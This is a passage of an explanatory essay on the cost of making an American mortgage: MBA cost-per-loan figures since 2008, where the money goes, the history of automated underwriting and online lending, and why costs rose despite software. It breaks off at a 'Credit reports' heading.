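# Will AI lower costs in heavily regulated industries, and how fast?

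## What does it cost to make a mortgage, and where does the money go?

A mortgage is a loan secured by the borrower's home. Origination is the work of making one, from finding the borrower to closing the loan and selling it. American lenders have moved much of this work into software over the past thirty years, but a mortgage is still expensive to make. In the third quarter of 2026, the average loan cost its lender $11,615. That figure comes from the Mortgage Bankers Association (MBA), the industry trade group whose surveys are the usual source on lenders' costs, and Mortgage News Daily published it in November. Souza (2026), in *Independent mortgage banks slipped into the red during the third quarter*, reported that lenders lost an average of $30 on each loan that quarter, after earning $973 per loan the quarter before.

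Health care, law and bank compliance departments spend much of their money on trained people who read documents and check them against rules. Generative AI, meaning models that can read unstructured documents and produce text, code or other content, looks well suited to that work. Whether it will make these services cheaper depends partly on what the models can do and partly on what the money is spent on now. Mortgage lending is a good place to start because the Mortgage Bankers Association (MBA) has published lenders' costs in much the same form since 2008.

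### One loan, from application to sale

The average first mortgage was about $372,000 in the Mortgage Bankers Association's *Independent Mortgage Bankers Post Improved Net Production Profits in 2025* (2026). A borrower who wants a loan of that size deals first with a loan officer, who explains the choices, quotes a rate and takes the application. The federal SAFE Act requires loan officers to hold a state licence or a federal registration (Kan, *Economic and Market Outlook*, 2025). Bank employees register, while loan officers at other lenders have to pass a test and get the licence.

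Federal disclosure rules require a lender to send a Loan Estimate, a standard form that lists the rate and closing costs, within three business days of receiving six facts: the borrower's name, income and Social Security number, the property's address and estimated value, and the loan amount. If the lender's own fees later rise without a reason the rules accept, the lender must refund the difference.

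A processor then builds the file. This person collects pay stubs, tax forms and bank statements, confirms the borrower's job with the employer, and orders a credit report, an appraisal and a search of the property's title. The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives the borrower a right to correct errors in the credit report. The appraiser holds a separate state licence, and federal rules forbid the lender from pressuring the appraiser for a higher value.

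The file goes next to an underwriter, who decides whether the lender should make the loan. Most underwriters use automated underwriting software, which checks whether an application meets set lending standards. The software often sets conditions, such as supplying a missing bank statement or explaining a large deposit, and the underwriter confirms that they are met. Federal rules require the lender to judge in good faith, from documents, that the borrower can repay. If the lender denies the loan, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles the applicant to a specific reason.

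A closing agent collects the signatures, pays the seller and records the mortgage with the county. Depending on the state, the agent is a title company, an escrow company or a lawyer. The borrower must receive a second standard form, the Closing Disclosure, at least three business days before signing.

A depository, meaning a bank or credit union that funds itself with deposits, can keep the loans it makes. An independent mortgage bank takes no deposits and usually sells its loans. It funds each loan at closing from a short-term credit line, called a warehouse line, and needs a buyer so that it can repay the line. The largest buyers are Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that set many of the standards loans must meet. Each publishes a long guide, and the lender promises by contract that every loan it sells complies. If a reviewer later finds, say, that the processor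 miscalculated the borrower's income, the buyer can issue a repurchase demand, which obliges the lender to buy the loan back.

Many mortgage applications never close because the borrower fails to qualify, finds a better rate or loses the house to another buyer. Pull-through is the share of applications that end in a closed loan. Swanson reports in *Mortgage Lender Profits, Pull-Through, and Production Improve in 2009* that it was 56.59% in 2008 and 68.44% in 2009. A lender therefore needed about 177 applications for every 100 closings in 2008 and about 146 in 2009.

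The lender pays staff to work on all those applications and spreads the cost over the loans that close. Suppose each application costs *b* to handle and each closing costs a further *a*, mostly commission. The cost per closed loan is then *a* + *b*/*p*, where *p* is pull-through. If *b* is $2,000, a lender spends about $610 more per closed loan at 2008's pull-through than at 2009's. The true effect is probably smaller, since many unsuccessful applications end before the lender has spent much on them, but Kan calls pull-through a big determinant of cost per closed loan.

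### What makes an industry heavily regulated

As far as costs are concerned, an industry is heavily regulated when the law licenses its workers, rules prescribe how they work, errors carry liability, and outsiders examine the results. Mortgage lending has all four features. Loan officers and appraisers hold licences. Disclosure rules fix the forms and deadlines. A mistake can lead to a refund, a lawsuit or a repurchase demand. State regulators examine independent mortgage banks, federal agencies examine most depositories, and loan buyers run their own checks. The examinations are also becoming more data-driven. According to a compliance vendor's notice in Mortgage News Daily, California will use a standard file, the Mortgage Compliance Dataset, in its 2027 exams.

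Many industries have one or two of these features. A software firm can be liable for a faulty product, but its programmers need no licence and no examiner reads their code. Hospitals have all of the features, and law and bank compliance come close. Lawyers need a licence and can lose it, but nobody routinely inspects their files. Examiners check bank compliance work closely, but most analysts need no personal licence. Together, these features tie cost to human time. A lender can buy software that reads a pay stub in a second, but it still needs a file that satisfies an examiner and still bears the loss if the software misreads the number.

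### The cost since 2008

The MBA counts everything a lender spends on production, including a share of corporate overhead. Masoud and Walsh set out the arithmetic for profit in *MBA Chart of the Week*, and it works the same way for cost. Dividing the total by the number of loans gives dollars per loan. Dividing it by the dollars lent and multiplying by 10,000 gives basis points, or hundredths of a percent. On a $300,000 loan, 300 basis points is $9,000.

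The series starts in 2008 because the Mortgage Bankers Association (MBA) replaced its older cost studies with a new report that year, and some of the new figures were not comparable with the old ones (American Banker, *Independents Post Profit Per Loan for '08 Second Half*). Swanson gives the first two annual costs, $4,717 in 2008 and $3,685 in 2009. The 2018 figure comes from the MBA's *Chart of the Week*. For 2019 and 2020, the cost is revenue (Mortgage News Daily, *Mortgage Banks Report 2020 Financials Shattered Last Years Records*) minus profit (National Mortgage News). The 2022 and 2023 figures come from the MBA's *IMB Production Losses Reach Series High in 2023* (2024), and those for the last two years of the series come from its 2025 results.

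The third column of the table converts each cost into 2025 dollars using the US consumer price index, which rose by about half, from an average of about 215 in 2008 to about 322 in 2025. From 2019 on, the cost in basis points is revenue minus profit (or plus loss), both measured in basis points.

| Year | Cost per loan | In 2025 dollars | Basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $4,717 | $7,050 | about 200–240 |
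| 2009 | $3,685 | $5,530 | about 150–200 |
| 2018 | $8,278 | $10,610 | n/a |
| 2019 | $7,534 | $9,490 | 298 |
| 2020 | $7,578 | $9,430 | 277 |
| 2022 | $10,624 | $11,690 | 346 |
| 2023 | $11,258 | $11,900 | 366 |
| 2024 | $11,076 | $11,370 | 335 |
| 2025 | $11,094 | $11,090 | 326 |

The early basis-point figures are estimates, and two ways of calculating them give different results. Swanson reports a 2008 profit of $305 per loan, or 15.4 basis points, which implies an average loan of about $198,000 and a cost of about 238 basis points. Swanson also reports fees and marketing income of 211 basis points. Adding roughly 7 basis points for interest earned while loans sat on the warehouse line and subtracting the profit gives a cost nearer 200.

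The cost of making a mortgage rose 135% between 2008 and 2025, or about 57% after inflation. Of the $6,377 increase, roughly $2,300 is inflation and roughly $4,000 is real. Measured in basis points of the loan amount, the cost rose by somewhere between a third and three-fifths. Neither real dollars nor basis points is clearly the right measure. Real dollars suit the paperwork better, because checking a tax return takes the same effort on a small loan as on a large one. Basis points suit sales better, because loan officers often earn a percentage of the amount lent.

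The size of the increase also depends on the starting year. Loans were scarce in 2008, and the cost per loan was high for the period. The real cost has doubled since 2009, when a wave of refinancing spread costs over more loans. Most of the real increase had happened by 2018, when the cost was $10,610 in 2025 dollars, only about 4% below its 2025 level. The real cost fell by about 7% between 2023 and 2025. The causes of the long rise include wages, third-party charges and swings in volume.

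The Mortgage Bankers Association's *IMBs Production Profits Remain Flat in First Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports production costs of $11,898 per loan, or 336 basis points, against an average of $7,903 since 2008. This comparison overstates the increase because the average isn't adjusted for inflation. Costs also tend to be higher in first quarters. The record, according to MBA reports cited by Fannie Mae, is $13,171 in the first quarter of 2023, well above that year's average.

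It is fairer to compare the $11,615 cost per loan in the third quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025, when the Mortgage Bankers Association found a cost of $11,109, or 326 basis points. The increase is 4.6%. Souza reports volumes of $632 million and 1,848 loans per company, which put the new cost at about 340 basis points. Souza also reports that revenue fell by about $325 per loan from the second quarter. Profit fell by about $1,000, so costs must have risen by nearly $700.

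These averages cover very different firms. Masoud and Walsh find that in 2025 the most profitable fifth of lenders spent $10,074 per loan and the least profitable fifth spent $12,603. The gap between these groups averaged $941 from 2008 to 2019 and $2,626 from 2020 to 2025.

### Where the money goes

The best public breakdown comes from a separate benchmarking programme that the Mortgage Bankers Association (MBA) runs with the consultancy STRATMOR. It covers retail lending, in which the lender's own loan officers deal with the borrower. The MBA's *Chart of the Week* gives the totals, the average loan sizes and most of the shares for 2025. The dollar amounts by category and the basis points are calculated from those figures.

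| Retail loans, 2025 | Independents | Depositories |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost per loan | $12,209 | $16,320 |
| Sales | $7,330 (60%) | $6,850 (42%) |
| Fulfilment | $2,440 (20%) | $3,260 (20%) |
| Production support and corporate | $2,440 (20%) | $6,200 (38%) |
| Average loan | $342,037 | $489,451 |
| Total in basis points | 357 | 333 |

Sales is the largest cost for both groups. It includes commissions and salaries for loan officers and their assistants, marketing, and rent on sales offices. Fulfilment, which means processing, underwriting and closing, accounts for a fifth of the cost. If an independent lender could do all of its fulfilment for nothing, the average loan would still cost about $9,770 to make.

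The one-fifth figure somewhat understates the cost of paperwork. Quality control and the review of files after closing are counted under production support, legal staff under corporate costs, and a loan officer's assistant who spends the day collecting bank statements under sales. Software that reads documents could save time in all of these categories, though most sales spending goes to winning customers.

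Depositories spend about $4,100 more per loan than independents, and roughly $3,760 of that is support and corporate cost. Some of this difference is real and some is probably bookkeeping, since a bank has to decide how much of its head office cost to charge to the mortgage unit. In the 25 years of this series, depositories have had the higher cost per loan only in 2018 and from 2023 to 2025. They also make much larger loans, so their cost is lower as a share of the loan amount.

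The retail figure of $12,209 for independents is about $1,100 above the $11,094 in the MBA's annual report for the same year. The annual report covers all channels. The Mortgage Bankers Association's *Retail Production Channel Cost to Originate* (2021) explains that the retail series leaves out third-party loans, for which an outside broker or smaller lender finds the borrower, and consumer-direct loans, which lenders typically sell by phone or online. The lender does less of the selling on a third-party loan, which probably explains much of the gap. The samples also differ. The annual report covers independents and the mortgage subsidiaries of banks, but not banks that lend directly.

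Freddie Mac publishes a third measure of cost per loan, which covers only retail and consumer-direct lenders (*2024 Cost to Originate Study*, 2024). National Mortgage Professional's *Cost To Make A Mortgage* reports that this measure was $11,800 in the second quarter of 2025, when the MBA's all-channel cost was about $11,000. A quoted cost per loan has to be identified by series, and a forecast has to use the same series throughout.

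The MBA's headline numbers also appear to be simple averages across companies, so a lender that makes 500 loans a year counts as much as one that makes 50,000. That would explain why the latest results show an average loss of $30 per loan, which is less than one basis point of a typical loan, but also an average loss of four basis points. The series describes the typical lender better than the typical loan. If large lenders spend less per loan, the typical loan costs less than $11,615 to make.

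### Cost, price and closing time

Cost per loan is what the lender spends, while price is what the borrower pays through the interest rate and fees. The two can diverge for years. Between 2019 and 2020, the cost per loan rose by $44, while lenders' revenue per loan rose by nearly $2,800 because demand for refinancing exceeded their capacity. In 2023, by contrast, lenders spent $1,056 more on the average loan than they took in.

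Some mortgage expenses are also left out of the lender's cost. Borrowers pay directly for many appraisals, credit reports and inspections, and the Mortgage Bankers Association (MBA) counts only what remains after the borrower's payments. The MBA's *Chart of the Week* put that remainder at an average of $281 per loan from 2019 to 2021. A tool that made appraisals much cheaper could therefore save borrowers a meaningful amount but barely lower the MBA's cost figures.

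Closing time is the number of days from application to closing, and lenders and vendors often quote it as if it were a cost saving. Freddie Mac reports it separately from cost. According to National Mortgage News' *Pulte wants Freddie AU savings passed on to consumers* (2025), the company says lenders who make full use of its automated underwriting system spend $1,500 less per loan, have a 10% higher net margin and close five days sooner. The higher margin suggests that lenders keep at least some of the saving, and William Pulte, the federal official who oversaw Freddie Mac, asked for it to be passed on to consumers.

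A file can wait a week for an appraiser's visit without taking much of anyone's time. Closing five days sooner saves some interest on the warehouse line and may win customers from slower rivals. But a lender that keeps the same staff and closes the same number of loans will have almost the same cost per loan as before.

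## What did thirty years of automation change in mortgage lending?

Fannie Mae wanted automated underwriting to take $1,000 off the cost of making a mortgage and cut processing time from eight weeks to five days (McDonald, Pepe and colleagues, *Desktop Underwriter*, 1997). Lenders did change how they judge borrowers, and they now close some loans faster. The effect on cost is harder to establish, partly because the Mortgage Bankers Association's cost series starts in 2008, more than a decade after the main systems came into use.

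### Underwriting by hand

Before 1990, underwriters worked from a short list of limits. The most important were on the loan-to-value ratio (the loan divided by the price of the house) and the debt-to-income ratio (the borrower's monthly debt payments divided by monthly income). The usual ceilings were 28% of income for the mortgage payment and 36% for all debts, according to Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2018), *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit*. If an application met every limit, the decision was easy. If it missed one, the underwriter had to judge whether, say, a large down payment made up for heavy debts.

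Few borrowers default, so a single underwriter rarely saw enough bad loans to learn whether these judgements were right. When interest rates fall, many borrowers refinance at once, replacing their mortgage with a cheaper one, so lenders that worked by hand ran short of underwriters and had to hire quickly.

Countrywide, a fast-growing mortgage company, ran short of qualified underwriters in one of these booms. In 1991 it began to build the Countrywide Loan Underwriting Expert System (CLUES), a program designed to apply the rules human underwriters used. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, report that Countrywide mainly wanted more loans per employee and did not set out to change its lending standards. Its engineers therefore studied experienced underwriters' decisions and tried to write the reasoning down as rules. This was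 difficult, and Foote and colleagues quote the developers calling the process "intuitive rather than scientific".

CLUES, Countrywide's automated underwriting system, took selected information from the application, the credit report and the appraisal. It then either approved the loan with no further review or passed the file to an underwriter. Countrywide began using it in February 1993. By early 1995 it was processing more than 8,500 loans a month in over 300 branches, according to *Countrywide Loan-Underwriting Expert System* (Talebzadeh, Mandutianu and Winner, 1995).

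Countrywide had expected productivity to rise by 60%. American Banker's *IBM, Countrywide to Offer Expert System for Mortgages* described its plan to approve in as little as 10 seconds a loan that could take 40 minutes by hand. But 40 minutes of an underwriter's time was a small part of the cost of a loan. Even at a generous $60 an hour it came to $40, and Countrywide was spending more than $2,000 per loan at about that time. Its roughly 8,500 loans a month were spread across 300 branches, or about 28 each, so a branch would have saved at most 19 hours of work a month. That would have let it handle more loans in a boom, but it could hardly have employed fewer people.

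### Predicting default

Programs like CLUES were a dead end because they reproduced the underwriters' judgement without checking whether it was any good. Statisticians at Freddie Mac and elsewhere instead used records of past loans to estimate which features were associated with default. Credit scores, which lenders had used mostly for unsecured debts such as credit cards, proved very useful. Freddie Mac found that borrowers with scores below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as those with scores above 660. The debt-to-income ratio added little predictive power. Foote and colleagues explain that many defaults follow a shock such as losing a job, and a borrower with no income cannot pay even a small mortgage.

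Freddie Mac turned these results into a one-page worksheet that gave each application a number of risk units, with 15 as the limit. A borrower who puts down 10% and will spend more than half of income on debts gets 30 units, but a credit score above 790 takes off 16, so the loan passes with 14. Another borrower with the same down payment and much lighter debts but a score of 640 fails with 17. An underwriter who strictly applied the 36% ceiling would probably have rejected the first loan and approved the second.

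Freddie Mac could compare the worksheet with human underwriters because it had bought about 1,000 loans that its quality controllers later judged to be outside its guidelines. Underwriters spent six months re-examining all of them and accepted about half. Scoring 700 of the loans on the worksheet took a few hours. The worksheet also accepted about half, but not the same loans. Over the loans' first three years, foreclosures were almost three times as common among those the worksheet rejected as among those it accepted. The loans the underwriters rejected did about as well as the ones they accepted.

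Researchers later ran the same set of loans through two versions of Loan Prospector, the automated underwriting system that Freddie Mac built on this work. The last column of the table shows the rate of serious delinquency (payments 90 days late) among the accepted loans, relative to a rate of 1.00 for the whole set.

| Who judged the loans | Share accepted | Relative delinquency of accepted loans |
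|---|---|---|
| Human underwriters | 51.6% | 1.04 |
| Loan Prospector, 1995 version | 44.8% | about 0.2 |
| Loan Prospector, 2000 version | over 87% | 0.70 |

By 2000, Freddie Mac's software could accept far more of the borrowers in its test than human underwriters had, with a lower rate of serious delinquency among those accepted. Freddie Mac was testing its own product on an unusual set of loans, and the underwriters would probably have done better on a normal mix, but the gap is still wide.

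Freddie Mac released Loan Prospector to lenders in 1995 after a pilot in 1994. A lender entered the details of an application, and the system usually returned either "accept", which meant that Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis, or "caution", which meant that an underwriter had to examine it. Fannie Mae released Desktop Underwriter in June 1995. Its early versions mostly applied Fannie Mae's existing manual rules, and it adopted statistical rules like Freddie Mac's only around 1997. By 2023 lenders were using one of the two systems for about two-thirds of new mortgages.

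### Four days saved, and larger loans

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan could separate the effect of automation from that of new lending standards because the two systems started with different rules. They identified lenders that were already using each system at its public release and followed their loans from the years before adoption to 1996.

To measure the time saved, they compared each early adopter with three lenders of similar size and business that had neither system. Loan Prospector users cut the time from application to closing by 3.6 days relative to the matched lenders, and by 4.6 days on loans they sold to Freddie Mac. They also turned applicants down 11.3 days sooner. Desktop Underwriter users gained somewhat less. Fannie Mae's target had implied a saving of about seven weeks, and American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors* reported that the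 new systems were cutting closing times from weeks to days.

The study covers only the first three years, when many lenders had not yet connected the systems to the rest of their software, so the eventual saving may have been larger. But a modest effect would make sense, because the software shortened one decision and the lender still had to wait for the appraisal, the title search and the borrower's documents.

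Johnson and Tzur-Ilan measured the effect on credit by comparing lenders that used Loan Prospector with lenders that used Desktop Underwriter. Both groups had automated, so any difference in how much they lent should come from Freddie Mac's rules. Lenders had mostly picked the system of the company they already sold loans to, which makes it less likely that the bolder lenders all chose Loan Prospector.

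The comparison uses loans of more than 2.5 times the borrower's annual income. At 1995 interest rates and with a 20% down payment, payments on a loan of that size took about 27.5% of income, including property tax and insurance. A household that spent 8.5% on other debts, which was more than most did, therefore hit the old 36% ceiling. These large loans had made up 22% of the total, and Loan Prospector raised their share by about two percentage points. The average loan grew by about 5% of a year's income. House prices rose an extra 1.8% by 1996 where the market share of Loan Prospector's users was one standard deviation (4.4 percentage points) higher.

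Foote and colleagues, by contrast, judged that looser rules had only a small effect on house prices, because prices in poorer areas, where they expected the rules to matter most, did not rise faster than prices elsewhere in the late 1990s. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that borrowers at all income levels took larger loans, so poorer areas would not stand out. Their design is better suited to the question because they know which lenders changed their rules and when. Their estimate that the two systems could account for 16% growth in national house prices between 1993 and 2005 is much less certain, because it assumes that later adopters behaved like the first ones.

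### What lenders spent and what borrowers paid

In the late 1990s KPMG surveyed 19 large lenders and found that they spent between $2,400 and $2,800 to make a mortgage, about the same as in 1990. Industry veterans quoted in American Banker's *Mortgage Lenders Find Technology, By Itself, Not Much of a Cost-Saver* were disappointed. But consumer prices had risen by a fifth or more since 1990, so the real cost had fallen by nearly a fifth. KPMG's figures can't be combined with the Mortgage Bankers Association's, which come from a different survey.

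Lenders doubted that the software saved them money. They told American Banker that underwriters often retraced the computer's steps, which the survey's author attributed to distrust of the systems and fear of repurchase demands. Lenders also paid about $50 for every application they submitted, whether or not the system approved it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac refused to accept each other's decisions, so a lender that wanted to compare the two had to pay both. One lender quoted by Johnson and Tzur-Ilan said that, after fees, Loan Prospector "doesn't appear to net any cost saving".

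Some companies did better. Wachovia Mortgage said it had halved its underwriting costs by training loan officers to approve simple loans with Fannie Mae's software, so that it needed fewer processors and underwriters. Countrywide's cost per loan fell from more than $2,000 to $1,500 in five years. The company attributed the drop to doing work it had previously paid credit agencies, appraisers and mortgage insurers to do, so its underwriting software, CLUES, may have contributed little.

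Foote and colleagues' findings on the same decade, from the borrower's side, qualify the claim that automation never cut costs. The share of home purchase loans made by lenders with no office in the home's state rose from under 20% in 1990 to over 60% in 2000. These figures exclude mortgage companies and credit unions, so they mostly describe banks and savings institutions. Still, a lender that could evaluate applications remotely could compete for many more borrowers.

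Refinancing became faster as well. After adjusting for lender type, borrower and application volume, Foote and colleagues find that a refinance took around two months in the early 1990s, fewer than 30 business days by the end of the decade and close to 20 by 2005. Refinancing slowed after the 2008 financial crisis, when lenders faced more repurchase demands and new disclosure rules, but in 2018 it still took about ten fewer business days than before 1995. Purchase loans show no such trend, because buyers and sellers often choose a closing date that suits their move.

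The evidence on price tracks the money the lender keeps from each loan: the borrower's upfront payments, plus the gain on selling the loan and the value of the right to collect the monthly payments, minus what Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac charges for its guarantee. This amount fell sharply in the 1990s, fluctuated in the 2000s, and then rose, so that in 2018 it was higher than two decades earlier. Adjusting for the volume of applications barely changes the result.

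This measure includes both lenders' costs and their profits, so it can fall because lenders cut costs or because they compete harder. It can also rise when demand is strong, as lenders' revenue did in 2020. Costs and profits were probably both falling in the 1990s, since KPMG's figures suggest lower real costs and the growth of out-of-state lending suggests thinner margins. Neither source isolates the effect of software.

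### Lending online

In the 2010s a few lenders moved the whole application onto the internet. *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (Fuster, Plosser and colleagues, 2018) studies lenders whose customers could finish an application without speaking to a loan officer or visiting a branch. The best known, Rocket Mortgage, launched in 2015 and could approve a borrower in as little as eight minutes. These lenders' software collects bank statements and tax returns electronically, reads the documents that borrowers upload and flags missing or inconsistent figures. Their underwriters work in central offices, where each can specialise in part of the job. Between 2010 and 2016 these lenders' share of the market rose from 2% to 8%.

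Fuster and colleagues studied records of nearly all American mortgages from those years and found that online lenders got from application to closing about ten days (20%) faster than other lenders. The difference was 14.6 days for refinances and 9.2 for purchases. Most of the other lenders probably used automated underwriting already, so this gain came on top of the earlier one.

The extra speed doesn't seem to have come from careless checking. Among loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency that mainly serves lower-income borrowers, the authors found default rates about 25% lower at online lenders than at others, even after allowing for differences between the loans. Online lenders also slowed down less when applications doubled nationwide, with processing times rising by 7.5 days, compared with 13.5 days at traditional lenders.

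Lenders had valued this kind of capacity for some time. Countrywide more than doubled its lending in two years during the refinancing boom of the early 2000s, and in *Countrywide Extends Its Automated Underwriting System* one of its executives said the company's underwriting software had helped make that possible. A lender that can take on more loans without hiring in proportion should have a lower cost per loan in a boom. Whether its cost per loan stays lower after the boom depends on how quickly it can cut its other costs.

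Fuster and colleagues judged efficiency by speed, defaults, the response to demand and how readily borrowers refinanced, but did not measure cost per loan. They found no significant difference in interest rates between online and other lenders, so if online lenders were making loans more cheaply, they were not passing the saving on through the rate. They may have kept it or spent it on advertising, or there may have been no saving.

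Li and Zhou (2026), in *Investing in the Shadows*, extend the question to banks and to the many independent lenders that are not online specialists. They use job advertisements since 2010 to measure each lender's investment in technology staff, and match these to its lending. Lenders that sought more technology workers later made more loans and gained market share, which Li and Zhou treat as signs of higher productivity. This is only an association, since a lender that expects to grow may hire programmers in advance. A lender can also gain market share while spending more on each loan.

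Technology may also explain less of the industry's recent history than people often assume. The three largest online lenders raised their combined market share from 2% in 2010 to 13% in 2021, and non-bank lenders as a group also grew enormously over that period. In Li and Zhou's model of the industry, strong demand and tighter regulation of banks account for most of the non-banks' growth. They also find that labour was the industry's largest expense, well ahead of data processing, hardware and software.

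### What lenders said in 2022

In August 2022, Fannie Mae asked 206 senior executives at 187 lenders what their investment in digital tools had achieved. The table gives the results for the 176 lenders that had invested at least a little, as reported in *Costs and Impact of Digitization Efforts on Cost Efficiency* (2022).

| Goal | Lenders calling their digital tools very or somewhat effective |
|---|---|
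| Improving the borrower's experience | 79% |
| Closing faster or raising productivity | 70% |
| Improving the quality of work | 68% |
| Lowering compliance costs or risks | 39% |
| Reducing origination costs | 37% |
| Smoothing swings in staffing | 34% |
| Turning fixed costs into variable ones | 31% |

In answer to a separate question, 7% of these lenders reported significant savings, 52% reported some, 19% said they had roughly broken even, and 8% said they had spent more than they saved. The two sets of answers are consistent if most of the savings were small.

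These are executives' opinions, and the timing probably made them gloomier. Interest rates had risen quickly and applications had collapsed, so lenders were spreading their costs over fewer loans. The average cost per loan had just reached a record $10,937, according to *Lenders Discuss Loan Costs and Efficacy of Recent Tech Investments* (Duncan, 2022). But executives who have approved a large technology budget have some reason to say it worked.

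Fannie Mae also asked lenders what had pushed costs up over the previous two years. The most common answer, from 49% of lenders, was the processors, underwriters and closers whose work the software was supposed to reduce. Compliance and legal costs came next at 37%. When asked what had brought costs down, lenders most often named technology, and 37% listed back-office systems among the main reasons. But personnel's share of production costs rose from about 64% in early 2010 to a peak of 70% in mid-2020, though a refinancing boom was under way by then and commissions rise with lending.

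Thirty-two percent of the lenders expected technology for customers to be one of their fastest-growing costs, more than named any other category. Some complained that their main software suppliers raised prices every year. Fannie Mae (2024) reported in April that many lenders still considered their technology suppliers indispensable and worried about their rising cost. Lenders wanted more competition among suppliers, but the expense of connecting a new system to their existing ones could discourage them from switching.

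## Why did the cost per loan not fall?

After inflation, the average mortgage cost about $4,000 more to make in 2025 than in 2008. Regulation gets much of the blame, but lenders and analysts offer six other explanations: lenders make too few loans to cover their overheads, pay commissions that grow with house prices, work on applications that never close, pay more for credit reports, pay higher wages for the same work, and use new software without replacing old procedures. Lenders' published figures allow a rough dollar estimate for each.

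### Fewer loans and slow layoffs

Rent, software licences and salaries stay much the same when lending falls, so they are spread over fewer loans. The Mortgage Bankers Association reports that the average company's loan count fell 12% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, from 1,973 to 1,729, while its cost per loan rose 7%. Total spending, which is loan count multiplied by cost per loan, fell only about 6%, from $21.9 million to $20.6 million. About half of a lender's costs therefore behaved as if they were fixed over that quarter.

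In the third quarter of 2026, companies closed 6% fewer loans than in the second quarter, but total spending hardly changed, so the cost per loan rose by nearly as much as lending fell. Souza quotes Marina Walsh, the trade group's head of industry analysis, who said the number of production employees (sales, fulfilment and support staff) per company was "relatively flat" over the quarter and higher than a year before. Walsh expected lenders to cut staff faster through early 2027.

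Lenders are slow to adjust their staff when lending rises or falls. *MBA Chart of the Week Apr. 22 2022* (MBA Newslink, 2022) shows that they increased their production staff by 24% in 2021, to a record average of 554 per company. Interest rates then rose, and the average company went from closing 16,590 loans in 2021 to 8,371 in 2022, according to *IMB Loans Closed Per Production Employee Per Month* (Masoud and Walsh, 2023). Its real cost per loan rose by about $1,400. Between 2008 and 2009, a wave of refinancing lowered the real cost per loan by about $1,500. A very large swing in lending therefore seems to change the cost per loan by roughly $1,500.

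Overheads alone don't explain this, because big lenders would then spend much less per loan than small ones. Freddie Mac's *Cost to Originate Study* (2021) found that large lenders spent $9,069 per loan in the last quarter of 2020, while small ones spent $8,198. The study doesn't adjust for loan type, but the result suggests that cost depends on how well a lender's staffing matches its current workload.

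Loan volume doesn't explain the long rise well. Lending was slow in both 2008 and 2025. National Mortgage Professional's *Indie Bankers' Profit-Per-Loan Down Nearly $1,000 Year-Over-Year in 2013* gives an average of 7,857 loans per company in 2013, and the average was not much lower in 2025, at 7,273. Freddie Mac compared two slumps with similar lending, in late 2018 and the third quarter of 2023, and found that retail lenders' costs had risen by $2,400 per loan. Inflation accounts for about $2,000 of that.

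In 2025, loans per company rose by 16% (14% among companies that reported in both years), but the cost per loan stayed at about $11,100. If half of all costs were fixed, the extra loans should have cut the cost per loan by around $700. The true figure is probably lower, because lenders can adjust more of their costs in a year than in a quarter, but something must have pushed costs up. The Mortgage Bankers Association named rising wages, third-party charges and lower pull-through.

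### Commissions on larger loans

Sales accounts for 60% of what an independent lender spends on a retail loan. Commissions often increase with the amount lent, so the same sale costs the lender more when house prices rise. Software that speeds up underwriting does not reduce these commissions.

The average loan grew from about $198,000 in 2008 to about $340,000 in 2025, which after inflation is an increase of about 15%, or $44,000 in 2025 dollars. Independent lenders' retail sales costs are about 214 basis points of the loan amount. If all of those costs grew in line with loan size, larger loans added about $940 to the real cost per loan. If only half did, because the rest is salaries, marketing and rent, the increase was about $470. Narrowing that range would require separating commissions from other sales costs, which the published breakdown doesn't do.

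Indirect evidence suggests that much of lenders' pay is variable. RISMedia (2022) reports that personnel cost $5,272 per loan in 2020 and $5,971 in 2021, while the average production employee's monthly closings fell from 3.3 loans to 2.5. Multiplying cost per loan by loans per employee gives personnel spending per production employee, which fell from about $17,400 a month to $14,900. Salaries rarely fall by a seventh in a year. Some of the drop may reflect lower-paid new hires, but much of it probably came from lower commissions, bonuses and overtime.

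This kind of pay protects lenders in a slump but limits their savings in a boom. In 2020, a record year for profits, the retail cost per loan fell by only $453, according to MBA Newslink.

Commissions can't explain the latest increase, though. Average loan balances fell in the second and third quarters of 2026, which should have reduced commissions slightly, but the cost per loan still rose in the third quarter.

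### Applications that never close

In the first half of 2025, depositories closed 55% of their retail applications, the lowest share since 2000. Independents closed 69%, their lowest since 2012. The Mortgage Bankers Association counts an application only if it contains the six facts that trigger a Loan Estimate, and says the rates would be lower if it included leads and preapprovals.

Independents spend about $2,440 on fulfilment for each closed retail loan. At a pull-through rate of 69%, that is about $1,680 per application, assuming every application takes the same amount of work. Dividing $1,680 by another pull-through rate gives the fulfilment cost per closed loan at that rate.

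| Pull-through | Applications per 100 closings | Fulfilment cost per closed loan |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 125 | $2,100 |
| 75% | 133 | $2,240 |
| 69% | 145 | $2,440 |
| 60% | 167 | $2,800 |
| 55% | 182 | $3,060 |

When a lender's pull-through is near 69%, each percentage point it loses adds about $35 to its cost per closed loan. If a failed application takes only half as much work as a successful one, the differences in the table shrink by about two-fifths.

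Depositories spend about $3,260 on fulfilment. An independent with a depository's pull-through would spend nearly as much (bottom row), so depositories' higher fulfilment cost may be due less to slow staff than to the number of applications they lose.

Lenders told the trade group that applications fall through because borrowers apply to several lenders and pick one, fail to qualify, worry about their jobs, or back out when they see the full payment with taxes and insurance. Online applications may have made multiple applications more common, since a borrower can now apply to three lenders in an evening. Walsh blames lost applications for workers closing fewer loans in 2025 than in 2018. "It's not that workers have become more inefficient," Walsh said in National Mortgage News' *MBA cautions lenders of falling productivity, pull-through* (2025), expressing hope that technology could identify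 applications that will fall through earlier in the process.

*Falling pull-throughs signal borrowers closely watching rate moves* (Lee, 2026) reports that pull-through was still declining in May 2026, as rates climbed. The finding comes from Optimal Blue, which tracks borrowers who have locked in an interest rate, so it describes a later stage than the application.

But independents' 69% pull-through rate is about the same as the industry's in 2009 and well above the 57% of 2008. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but changes in pull-through have probably added something to costs since 2021 and very little since 2008.

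### Credit reports

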